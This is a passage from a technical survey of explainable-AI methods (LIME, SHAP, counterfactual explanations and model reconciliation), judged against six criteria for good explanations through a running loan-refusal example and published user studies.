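Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) raise the same problem for LIME in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, where they ask of each contribution, "compared to what?" Removing a word from a text is easy, but a loan model only accepts valid salaries, so LIME has to replace one salary with another, and it is unclear which one to use. The choice of replacement is also a problem for pictures. If LIME fills the missing patches of a photo with grey, the photo's grey areas will seem to have no effect. If it fills them with a blurred version of the photo, the model will seem to ignore colour and rely only on fine texture.

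SHAP software usually compares a prediction with a sample of the data. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of unwanted background signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, used 250 randomly chosen observations, in line with the SHAP documentation's advice that 100 to 1,000 are generally enough. This suits astronomers who want to know what affects the signal overall. It suits a refused applicant less well, because it would compare them with a random group of other people.

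*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual scores as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the model's output for one case and E(f(x)) is its average output. But people may not have expected the average, which may not even be a possible outcome. If a lender approves 60% of applicants and its model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the average is 0.6, which no applicant can receive.

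Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, conclude that the person receiving an explanation should choose the references, meaning the cases theirs is compared with. For example, a student who gets a B+ from grading software should be able to compare their work with submissions that got an A−, rather than with the whole class. They tried this on a loan-default model built on data from the lending company Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a 0.28 risk of default, high enough for a refusal.

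| Compared with | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt relative to income | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Three features seemed irrelevant when the refused applicant was compared with all applicants, but they helped explain the refusal when the comparison was with accepted applicants. Recently opened accounts ranked first in both comparisons, so a better comparison group does not always change the main reason.

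Merrick and Taly also proved that scores against a group equal the average of the scores against each of its members. This average can hide large individual scores. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but it had the largest score of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others, so the effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

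Recent papers disagree about how much the choice of reference matters. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that drawing a new sample of reference data can change the explanation of the same output from the same model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice has a negligible effect, but it compares a model's training data with the full dataset, which it assumes have similar distributions. These are two samples of the same population, so they provide nearly the same foil, whereas replacing all applicants with accepted ones changes the question being answered.

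An algorithm can also select more relevant references. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares each unusual reading with the readings most similar to it, but this choice is still a guess about which alternative the person has in mind.

### The largest score and the cause people would cite

LIME limits an explanation to K features, which makes it easy to give someone one to three reasons. SHAP scores every feature, but a designer can choose to show only the few with the largest scores. Both methods select reasons by the size of their effect on the output. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that explanation interfaces often choose features by this kind of statistical weight, but relevance to a person also depends on their interests and expectations.

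SHAP partly accounts for what is normal. When the model is a weighted sum and the reference is the whole population, a feature at its average value scores zero, so ordinary values tend to drop out of the explanation. But distance from the average doesn't show how rare a value is. If people's time in a job varies widely, two years below the average may be quite common, while a single missed payment may be rare. A rare value can also score low because the model gives that feature little weight. Neither LIME nor SHAP accounts for what the applicant already knows.

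Dividing credit among features can conflict with how people choose causes. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People would explain the long wings by the temperature, because the wings can't grow long without it, whereas either mutation would do. But SHAP gives the temperature and the mutation half the credit each when it compares a long-winged beetle that has one mutation with a beetle that has neither the temperature nor a mutation. LIME and SHAP don't account for which causes people would choose, though a designer can add this, for instance by asking people which features matter to them.

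### Whether approximations count as explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that LIME, SHAP and similar approximations resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. Newtonian physics is wrong at very large and very small scales, but engineers can use it because they know where it works. An approximation of an AI model also works only within some range of inputs, and people who don't know the range may be misled.

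They adapt Miller's arthropod example to show how this can happen. Someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will not change their mind on hearing that it has three wings, since it has probably lost one. If it has two, they may decide it is a fly. No single weight for "wings" describes both reactions. An expert can use an approximation as a "do it yourself kit" for working out what would happen if the input were different, but a loan applicant needs to be given the answer.

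Even experts may not know the limits of these scores. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. At one company, managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuitions, which tests only plausibility.

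Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, defends approximation against Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. Science relies on useful falsehoods, which philosophers call idealisations. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles don't interact, which hardly affects the result at low pressure and high temperature. The philosopher Fleisher argues that feature scores work the same way, distorting the model to show which features made the difference.

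Sullivan accepts the principle but doubts that LIME and SHAP satisfy it. A suitable test would be to remove every feature that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the decision stays the same. Sullivan knows of no experiment that has done this. The loan example shows how a short explanation could fail. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with customer A and mentions only the missed payment, because it has the largest score. If the other three figures were the same as A's, the applicant would score 9 and get the loan, so the missed payment was not enough by itself to cause the refusal.

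### How much the scores reveal about the model

Merrick and Taly give a case in which SHAP gives a nonzero score to a feature that the model doesn't use. A moving company's model recommends every man and no woman. In the company's data, 50% of applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women, none of whom are good at lifting. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it gives sex and lifting ability the same score, 0.05. This happens because SHAP averages the model's output over people who share the known features, and everyone in the data who lifts well is a man, so lifting ability reveals sex. An auditor would think that lifting ability affects the model's recommendations as much as sex does.

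Filling the gaps independently of the known features solves this problem, giving sex a score of 0.10 and lifting a score of zero. But Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because independent filling creates combinations that never occur in real data, and the model's output for these may be meaningless. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial combinations, so the scores made the models look fair. *Null importance* (2026) explains that even the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function.

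Even with a suitable value function, the scores may not say what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. *Complete* means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. *Linear* means that if the features don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own. The theorem makes two assumptions:

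- The feature can vary around the person's value, and some of the reference data lies outside the small range in question.
- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do.

Someone might use only a feature's score to decide whether raising that feature would raise or lower the output. Under these assumptions, no rule for doing so can guarantee a better balance of false alarms and missed cases than random guessing.

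In a model with one feature, completeness requires the feature's SHAP score to equal a person's output minus the average output. Two models can have the same values for both, and therefore give the same score, even though one model's output rises and the other's falls as the feature increases from the person's current value. Kumar and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2 and a SHAP score of +2, which might encourage them to increase $x$ further. But 2 is the maximum output, so any change to $x$ would lower it.

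A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, but the scores might work better on real models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores revealed the direction and size of a feature's effect. SHAP was about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images no method did much better than guessing. Other researchers found further failures. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that for some yes-or-no functions, irrelevant features get larger scores than relevant ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary scores fail, and proposed scoring groups of features instead.

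The impossibility theorem concerns small changes around one input, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about the difference between an applicant and a reference customer. It also doesn't apply to linear models such as the loan scorecard. For more complicated models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and observing the output. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a group of ten features matters, without false alarms.

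In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision itself reveals. They proved that SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Simple models like shallow trees are also the ones that people have the best chance of reading directly, as Rudin recommends.

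Correlated features cause another problem when a developer retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stay stable under retraining and include every feature. The program Lean checked the proof. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their credit example, income is the most important feature in about half of the retrained models, and debt relative to income is in the other half, so the reason a lender gives could depend on the random numbers used in training.

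Caraker and colleagues don't think SHAP is at fault, since it correctly calculates each model's Shapley values. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. This shows more consistently which features matter in the data. But only one model rejected the applicant, and the average may not accurately describe how that model works.

### How LIME and SHAP do on the six criteria

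LIME meets the criterion of *causes* because it changes the inputs and measures the effect on the output. SHAP meets it only if its value function fills in missing features independently of the known ones, since the original definition can credit a feature for a mere correlation. Letting the explainee choose the reference improves *relevance* as well as contrast, but the scores still don't show a refused applicant what to change. *Conversation* requires a separate system to turn the scores into prose and answer follow-up questions. To establish *faithfulness*, someone has to check that the model is simple enough, at least near the input, for the scores to describe it.

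| Criterion | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Partly met | Partly met |
| Selection | Partly met | Partly met |
| Causes | Met | Partly met |
| Relevance | Partly met | Partly met |
| Conversation | Not met | Not met |
| Faithfulness | Partly met | Partly met |

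## Counterfactual explanations

LIME and SHAP scores show a refused loan applicant what counted against them, but not what would have got them the loan. A *counterfactual explanation* shows this by describing a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000.

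Wachter and colleagues argue that the European Union's data protection law gives people no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision, and companies have reasons to keep their algorithms secret. A company can give a counterfactual without revealing how its model works, and the applicant can use the counterfactual without understanding the model. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

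### Searching for the nearest different outcome

Training a model usually means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights until its outputs fit. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, until the output reaches a chosen target:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

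Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the counterfactual, $f_w$ is the model with weights $w$, and $y'$ is the target output. The squared term penalises missing the target, and $d$ penalises moving away from the original. The search repeatedly increases λ, which gives the squared term more weight, until the output is close enough to the target.

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the *median absolute deviation* of feature $k$, which measures how far a typical value lies from the feature's median. Dividing by it makes a change count less if people vary widely on that feature. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, favours counterfactuals that change only a few features.

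Counterfactual explanations depend heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes to each student's data would produce an average prediction. When they used plain squared distance, some answers required impossible grade averages, such as 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance above, the answers left the grade average alone and changed the exam score. For the black students in their examples, the answers also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

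Each counterfactual shows only one way the output depends on the input, and there may be many others. So a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model's output doesn't depend on race.

### Three correct answers to one refusal

The refused loan applicant scored 4 and needed 8. At least three different changes would have been enough.

| Change | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Years in job | Score |
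|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −3 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| Income of $60,000 | 12 | −3 | −3 | 2 | 8 |
| Six years in the job | 8 | −3 | −3 | 6 | 8 |
| No debt and one more year in the job | 8 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 8 |

All three answers are correct, and the search picks the nearest. But which one is nearest depends on how much the lender's other applicants vary. The next table gives the distances for three imaginary groups of applicants.

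| Median absolute deviation of income, debt and years in job | Income of $60,000 | Six years in the job | No debt and one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000, $20,000, 2 years | **1.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $10,000, $20,000, 4 years | 2.00 | **1.00** | 1.75 |
| $10,000, $40,000, 3 years | 2.00 | 1.33 | **1.08** |

The answer here depends on other people's finances, which have no bearing on whether this applicant could more easily get a raise, wait four years or pay off $30,000. The mathematics does not determine which answer this applicant needs. Wachter and colleagues recognise the problem. They offer their distance measure as a first choice to refine for each task, and suggest that several varied counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one.

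None of the three answers mentions the missed payment, even though it lowered the applicant's score by three points and was the main reason for the refusal when SHAP compared the applicant with customer A. Removing it alone would raise the score only to 7, which isn't enough to reverse the decision. An applicant who saw only these answers might wrongly conclude that the missed payment didn't matter.

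### The foil and the changed input

Miller distinguishes the foil from the counterfactual, which is the imagined case in which a cause did not occur. For the refused applicant, the foil is an output (approval) and the counterfactual is an input (an income of $60,000). *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that many researchers treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as closely related or even interchangeable. This does little harm when a model has only two outputs, because the only alternative to refusal is approval.

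When a model has more than two possible outputs, someone has to specify the foil. Suppose the lender offered a smaller loan to anyone who scored at least 6 but less than 8. An income of $50,000 would then change the outcome by raising the applicant's score to 6. This explains why they didn't get the smaller loan, but an applicant who expected the full loan needs to know that it would take $60,000. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives a similar case in which one change moves an input from class 2 to class 1 and another moves it to class 3. Someone who wants to know why the input isn't in class 3 needs to be told about the second change.

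A model that recognises 200 bird species has 199 possible foils for every answer, but some are more likely than others. Miller (2018) observes in *Contrastive Explanation* that people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow and not a magpie than why it is a crow and not an emu. A program could therefore choose a similar species as the foil, or use the decision it expects the user to make.

Even the right output may not answer the question. Miller distinguishes questions about an imagined alternative from questions that compare two things that happened, such as "Why did the lender refuse me but approve my colleague?" Of the three answers, only six years in the job explains the difference from the colleague, and none explains why the lender approved the applicant last year. *Why this and not that?* (2025) treats comparing two similar cases as a separate problem, with definitions partly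 inspired by Lipton's Difference Condition.

### Diverse and realistic counterfactuals

One response to having many correct answers is to show several. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE, which searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ at once by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{loss}\bigl(f(c_i), y\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}.$$

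The loss falls to zero once a counterfactual is safely past the threshold for the desired output $y$, so moving it further doesn't reduce the loss. The middle term keeps the counterfactuals close to the original input $x$, and the determinant $\det(K)$ rewards differences between them. For two counterfactuals, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between them. This is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if the distance is 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. The two λs set the weights on closeness and variety.

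In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals produced the desired output, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. But the more varied counterfactuals were further from the original input. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still used DiCE as a standard baseline for new methods.

A varied set of counterfactuals doesn't guarantee useful advice. One model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education would earn no more than $50,000. One of DiCE's four counterfactuals for her was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. Another would have required her to get married, finish professional school and work 57 hours a week. Mothilal and colleagues think marriage appears in these counterfactuals because married people in the data have higher incomes. Users can prevent some bad suggestions by listing the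 features that may change or by setting limits on them.

A counterfactual can be informative even if it is useless as advice. In one example from DiCE, a model would have granted a defendant bail if he had been white. The defendant can't act on this, but someone checking the model for racial bias would want to know it.

Another approach is to restrict the search to realistic cases. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) warns that the nearest counterfactual may require a life-insurance applicant with a severe disability to do more sport. The paper's algorithm links similar people in the data and treats a link as longer if few people resemble the cases along it. It removes impossible links, such as one that makes a person younger, and then finds the shortest path from the applicant to someone the model approves with enough confidence. Applicants can also remove links they are unwilling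 to follow, such as one that requires a divorce.

### When changing one feature changes another

Following the advice in a counterfactual may also change factors it doesn't mention. Suppose the refused applicant raises their income to $60,000 by changing employers. Their time in the job falls to zero, so their score is only $12 - 3 - 3 + 0 = 6$, and the lender refuses them again.

The side effects can also help. In an example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a lender approves anyone for whom

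$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{bank balance} \geq \$225{,}000.$$

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 adds $3,000 to the balance, and a salary of $85,000 is enough:

$$85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000.$$

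Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest *action* rather than the nearest input. They work out the consequences of each action with a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature affects the others, and then check the lender's decision. They proved that changing only the features listed in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to produce the case it describes only if those features don't affect any others.

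The drawback is that someone has to know the causal model. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) treats the true model as unknown. Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because such models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that people may use a counterfactual to look for errors in their data. If the lender recorded the wrong income, correcting the record doesn't change how long the applicant has held the job. Causal knowledge therefore matters more for advice about the future than for checking a past decision.

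### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

The same search can also produce *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. A barely visible change to a photo can make an image model label it as something entirely different. Wachter and colleagues call such an example "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

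Wachter and colleagues argue that adversarial examples don't work as explanations because they usually spread tiny changes over many pixels and the altered images are not quite like real ones. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Su and colleagues found that changing a single pixel often makes a model misclassify a photo, so an adversarial example can be as sparse as a good explanation. Other researchers have printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and the models still misclassified the photographs, so the images can exist in the real world.

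Browne and Swift argue instead that the difference is whether the inputs mean anything to people. A change in income helps to explain a refusal, but a change in one pixel explains nothing, even if it alters the output just as reliably. This suggests that counterfactuals, like Rudin's scorecards, suit tables of meaningful features. To use counterfactuals on photos, someone would first have to find meaningful features inside the network.

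Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by their true labels. An adversarial example must be one the model misclassifies, whereas a counterfactual may describe someone who should get the loan. The applicant can't tell from the explanation alone which kind they have received.

### What user studies have found

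For several years, researchers invented counterfactual methods much faster than they tested them on people. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 methods and found that only 36 of 117 papers included a user study. It reports that researchers had tested only 21% of the methods themselves on users, though it also gives a count of 25 out of 100. Only seven papers compared one method with another in user tests. Most studies found that counterfactuals were useful, but many compared them only with giving no explanation.

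The review also questions the assumption that fewer changes are always better. It cites experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much higher than those with one. This still fits the rule of thumb of giving one to three reasons.

Later studies tested whether the properties that algorithms optimise are the ones that help people. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) had 100 people play a game in which they fed plants to aliens without knowing which plants were nutritious. After every two choices, the players saw what would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals. To make the other group's counterfactuals realistic, the researchers used only combinations that appeared in the training data. Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals, although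 the researchers had expected the realistic ones to teach them more. The two groups reported similar experiences, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference. However, the game was deliberately abstract, and players lacked the kind of knowledge that would make some suggestions seem absurd to a loan applicant.

Loan applicants seem to want suggestions that suit them personally. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of ways to reverse an imaginary loan refusal. Participants chose the option closer to the applicant's existing profile in only 63.81% of cases. The other option was easier by the researchers' estimate of how hard each feature is to change, but participants often disagreed with that estimate. One, for example, preferred changing employment type to borrowing less.

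The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, they used each person's choices to estimate how hard that person found it to change income, credit score, employment, education or the size of the loan. In the second, people chose counterfactuals based on these estimates over the nearest ones 80.2% of the time. One person ruled out a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments, and another ruled out a raise of more than 20% because it would mean changing jobs. Rounding the numbers made almost no difference. The loan refusals were hypothetical, so the study shows which advice people prefer but not whether they would follow it.

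Counterfactuals can also improve understanding. Choudhury and colleagues cite two experiments by Warren and colleagues, with more than 330 participants in total, in which people predicted a system's decisions. People were more accurate after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing causal explanations or no explanation. But *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes, found that counterfactual and causal explanations differed only in wording when the user could not change any of the relevant conditions.

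Standard measures of counterfactual quality are poor substitutes for asking people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven common measures, including how many features changed and by how much, with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, heart disease and obesity. Only one measure correlated significantly with overall ratings (0.307). It compares how close a counterfactual is to known cases in its new class with how close it is to cases in other classes. The other six correlations were all below 0.1.

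The pattern also varied by topic. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, which the model classified as edible or poisonous, but more comprehensive explanations for obesity, which had seven possible levels. The study was too small to detect modest effects within one topic, but it could have detected a correlation strong enough for a measure to replace human ratings.

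### How counterfactual explanations do on the six criteria

A counterfactual meets the *causes* criterion because changing the listed features, with everything else fixed, changes the model's output. It also meets *faithfulness* in a narrow sense, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered input and check the result. That check covers only the dependence the counterfactual describes, not the rest of the model's reasoning, and it doesn't apply to counterfactuals that a language model merely states about itself.

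Meeting the other criteria takes help from a person. For *contrast*, someone has to specify the foil if there are more than two outputs or the question compares two real cases. For *selection* and *relevance*, the applicant has to say which changes are possible and how hard they would be, and a designer has to record which features are unusual. A counterfactual is already short enough for *conversation*, and the applicant can reject a suggestion and ask for another, but answering other follow-up questions requires a separate system.

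| Criterion | Counterfactual explanations |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Partly met |
| Selection | Partly met |
| Causes | Met |
| Relevance | Partly met |
| Conversation | Partly met |
| Faithfulness | Met |

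## Planning systems that correct a user's mistaken beliefs

A counterfactual explanation changes the facts of a case and keeps the rule the same. But a decision can also surprise people because they are wrong about the rule. An applicant who doesn't know that a lender considers debt needs to be told so, while one who already knows needs a different explanation. *Model reconciliation* explains decisions by correcting such mistaken beliefs. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for *planning systems*, which work out a sequence of actions to reach a goal, such as the steps a robot takes to move a block.

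Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University is one of two that say their design has all the main properties of a good explanation. They take three properties from Miller: an explanation should be contrastive, selective and social, where "social" means that it takes the explainee's beliefs into account. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2021), they say they know of no other approach that touches on all three.

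### The system's model and the user's model

The *system's model* lists the system's assumptions about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The *user's model* is a similar list of what the user believes about the system. A plan is *optimal* in a model if it reaches the goal at the lowest cost according to that model. Users need an explanation when the system's plan is optimal in the system's model but not in their own.

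The explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model. Each has to agree with the system's model, and together they have to make the system's plan optimal in the user's model too. The smallest such set is the *minimally complete explanation*:

$$\min_{\widehat{M}} \; |\widehat{M} \,\triangle\, M_U| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's plan, $M_U$ is the user's model, and $\widehat{M}$ is the user's model after the corrections. $C(\pi, \widehat{M})$ is the plan's cost in the corrected model, and $C^*_{\widehat{M}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The expression between the bars counts the corrections.

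Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that can topple if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. The user doesn't know this.

| | System's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires | A tucked arm and a lowered torso | Neither |
| Tucking the arm | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Only tucks the arm |
| Crouching | Lowers the torso | Lowers the torso |

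A robot plans to carry a block across a room by picking it up, tucking its arm, moving, and putting the block down. The user thinks tucking the arm is a wasted step. One correction, that the robot can move only with its arm tucked, rules out the shorter plan and makes the robot's plan optimal under the user's corrected beliefs.

This explanation can fail if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. The robot's plan will then seem impossible, because the user still believes that tucking the arm doesn't lower the torso. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set of corrections that still explains the plan after any further true correction. In this example, the set consists of two corrections, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

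Even then, the user doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, so crouching seems just as good as tucking. The definition allows this because it only requires that no other plan be better. So the user doesn't learn from the explanation why the robot tucked its arm rather than just crouching.

### Searching for the smallest set of corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the user's model and makes one correction at a time. It tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones and stops when the system's plan is optimal in the corrected model. To find a minimally monotonic explanation, it starts from the system's model and looks for the largest set of corrections it can leave out. The plan must stay optimal whether the algorithm leaves out the whole set or any part of it.

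Both searches can be slow, because each check requires solving a planning problem, and ten differences between the models allow 1,024 combinations of corrections. In tests on four block-stacking problems, finding a minimally complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

The explanations were often, but not always, much shorter than a full list of differences. The table gives the number of corrections in Chakraborti and colleagues' tests on three standard types of planning problem.

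| Type of problem | Differences between the models | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

In the logistics problems, nearly every mistake in the user's model affected the plan, so even the shortest explanation exceeded the rule of thumb of one to three reasons.

### Two ways to explain the refused loan

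The same idea applies to the lender's formula, since the user's model can describe any kind of decision-making. Suppose the refused applicant thinks only income and years in the job count. They expect a score of 8 + 2 = 10, which is enough for approval.

| What the applicant thinks counts | Expected score now | Expected score after one more year in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Income and years in the job | 10 | 11 |
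| Income, years in the job and debt | 7 | 8 |
| Income, years in the job and missed payments | 7 | 8 |
| All four features | 4 | 5 |

Telling the applicant either that debt counts or that missed payments count is enough to make the refusal follow from what they believe. Either correction is therefore a minimally complete explanation. But either one alone leaves the applicant thinking that they are one point short when they are four short, and that one more year in the job would be enough.

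A minimally monotonic explanation doesn't solve this problem, because either correction alone is already monotonic. Learning about the other feature would only lower the expected score further. Both kinds of explanation ensure that the applicant sees why the lender refused, but the applicant may still not know how far they were from approval.

The correction also may not show what determined the lender's decision, because the lender would still refuse the loan if it ignored just the debt or just the missed payments.

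### The case for contrast and selection

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, argue that model reconciliation is *contrastive* even if the user never states a foil (the alternative they expected), because a plan that is optimal in the user's corrected model is at least as good as any alternative the user could propose. Users can also name the plans they expected. The system then needs to make only the corrections that show how its plan compares with those, and users can name more alternatives after each answer.

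How well this works depends on how the definition compares the system's plan with the alternative the user names. The 2021 paper requires the system's plan to be better, so a user who asks why Fetch didn't just crouch would learn that moving requires a tucked arm. The book requires only that the plan be no worse, so the system could treat the two plans as equally good and add nothing.

Questions that compare two real cases are harder. Suppose the applicant asks why the lender approved their colleague, who has the same income, debt and payment record but four more years in the job. Telling the applicant that debt counts doesn't identify the difference, because the two owe the same amount. But it lets them work out the answer, since they already know that years in the job count and would now expect a score of 7 for themselves and 11 for the colleague.

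*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes how to answer contrastive questions without a user's model, by treating each question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If someone asks why a robot didn't use a certain corridor, the planner can find the best route that does use it and compare that with the original route. The comparison shows how much worse the alternative is, but not which mistaken belief made it look better.

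The argument that model reconciliation is *selective* relies on it giving as few corrections as possible. But choosing the smallest set doesn't take into account how unusual or controllable a cause is, so the definition gives no reason to tell the loan applicant about missed payments rather than debt, even if a missed payment is much rarer.

People also value some corrections more than others. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, compared corrections that the method treats as equivalent and found that people preferred those about the effects of actions. A designer can account for this by weighting corrections differently, which doesn't require a new algorithm, but someone has to choose the weights.

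### Who supplies the user's model

The *social* property depends on knowing what the user believes. The 2017 paper assumes that the system has the user's model in PDDL, the same formal language as its own model. In the 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only the system's approximation of what the user believes, and write that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head".

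If the approximation is wrong, the explanation can fail. Suppose the applicant already knows that debt counts but thinks they owe $10,000 when they owe $30,000, and doesn't know that missed payments count. They expect a score of 8 − 1 + 2 = 9. Telling them that debt counts adds no new information, so the refusal still makes no sense to them.

When the system is unsure what the user believes, it can look for a *conformant* explanation, which works for every belief it considers possible. Telling the applicant that missed payments count would work in both cases, lowering the expected score from 10 to 7 if they didn't know that debt counts and from 9 to 6 if they were wrong about the amount. In one of the book's examples, a robot is uncertain about four points, so its explanation has to work for 16 possible versions of the user's model.

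Conformant explanations can include things the user already knows, which Sreedharan and colleagues say may annoy people and reduce their trust. The system can avoid this by asking what the user believes before deciding what to correct. However, the researchers note that using people's lack of knowledge to keep explanations short could amount to "lying by omission". The loan applicant who hears only about debt illustrates this concern.

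Another approach is to learn from other users. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) replaces an explicit model of the user's beliefs with a simple learned model that helps the system decide what information to give. According to the book, this model predicts whether each step of a plan will make sense to someone who has received certain information. It relies on new users having beliefs similar to those of the people who provided the training data.

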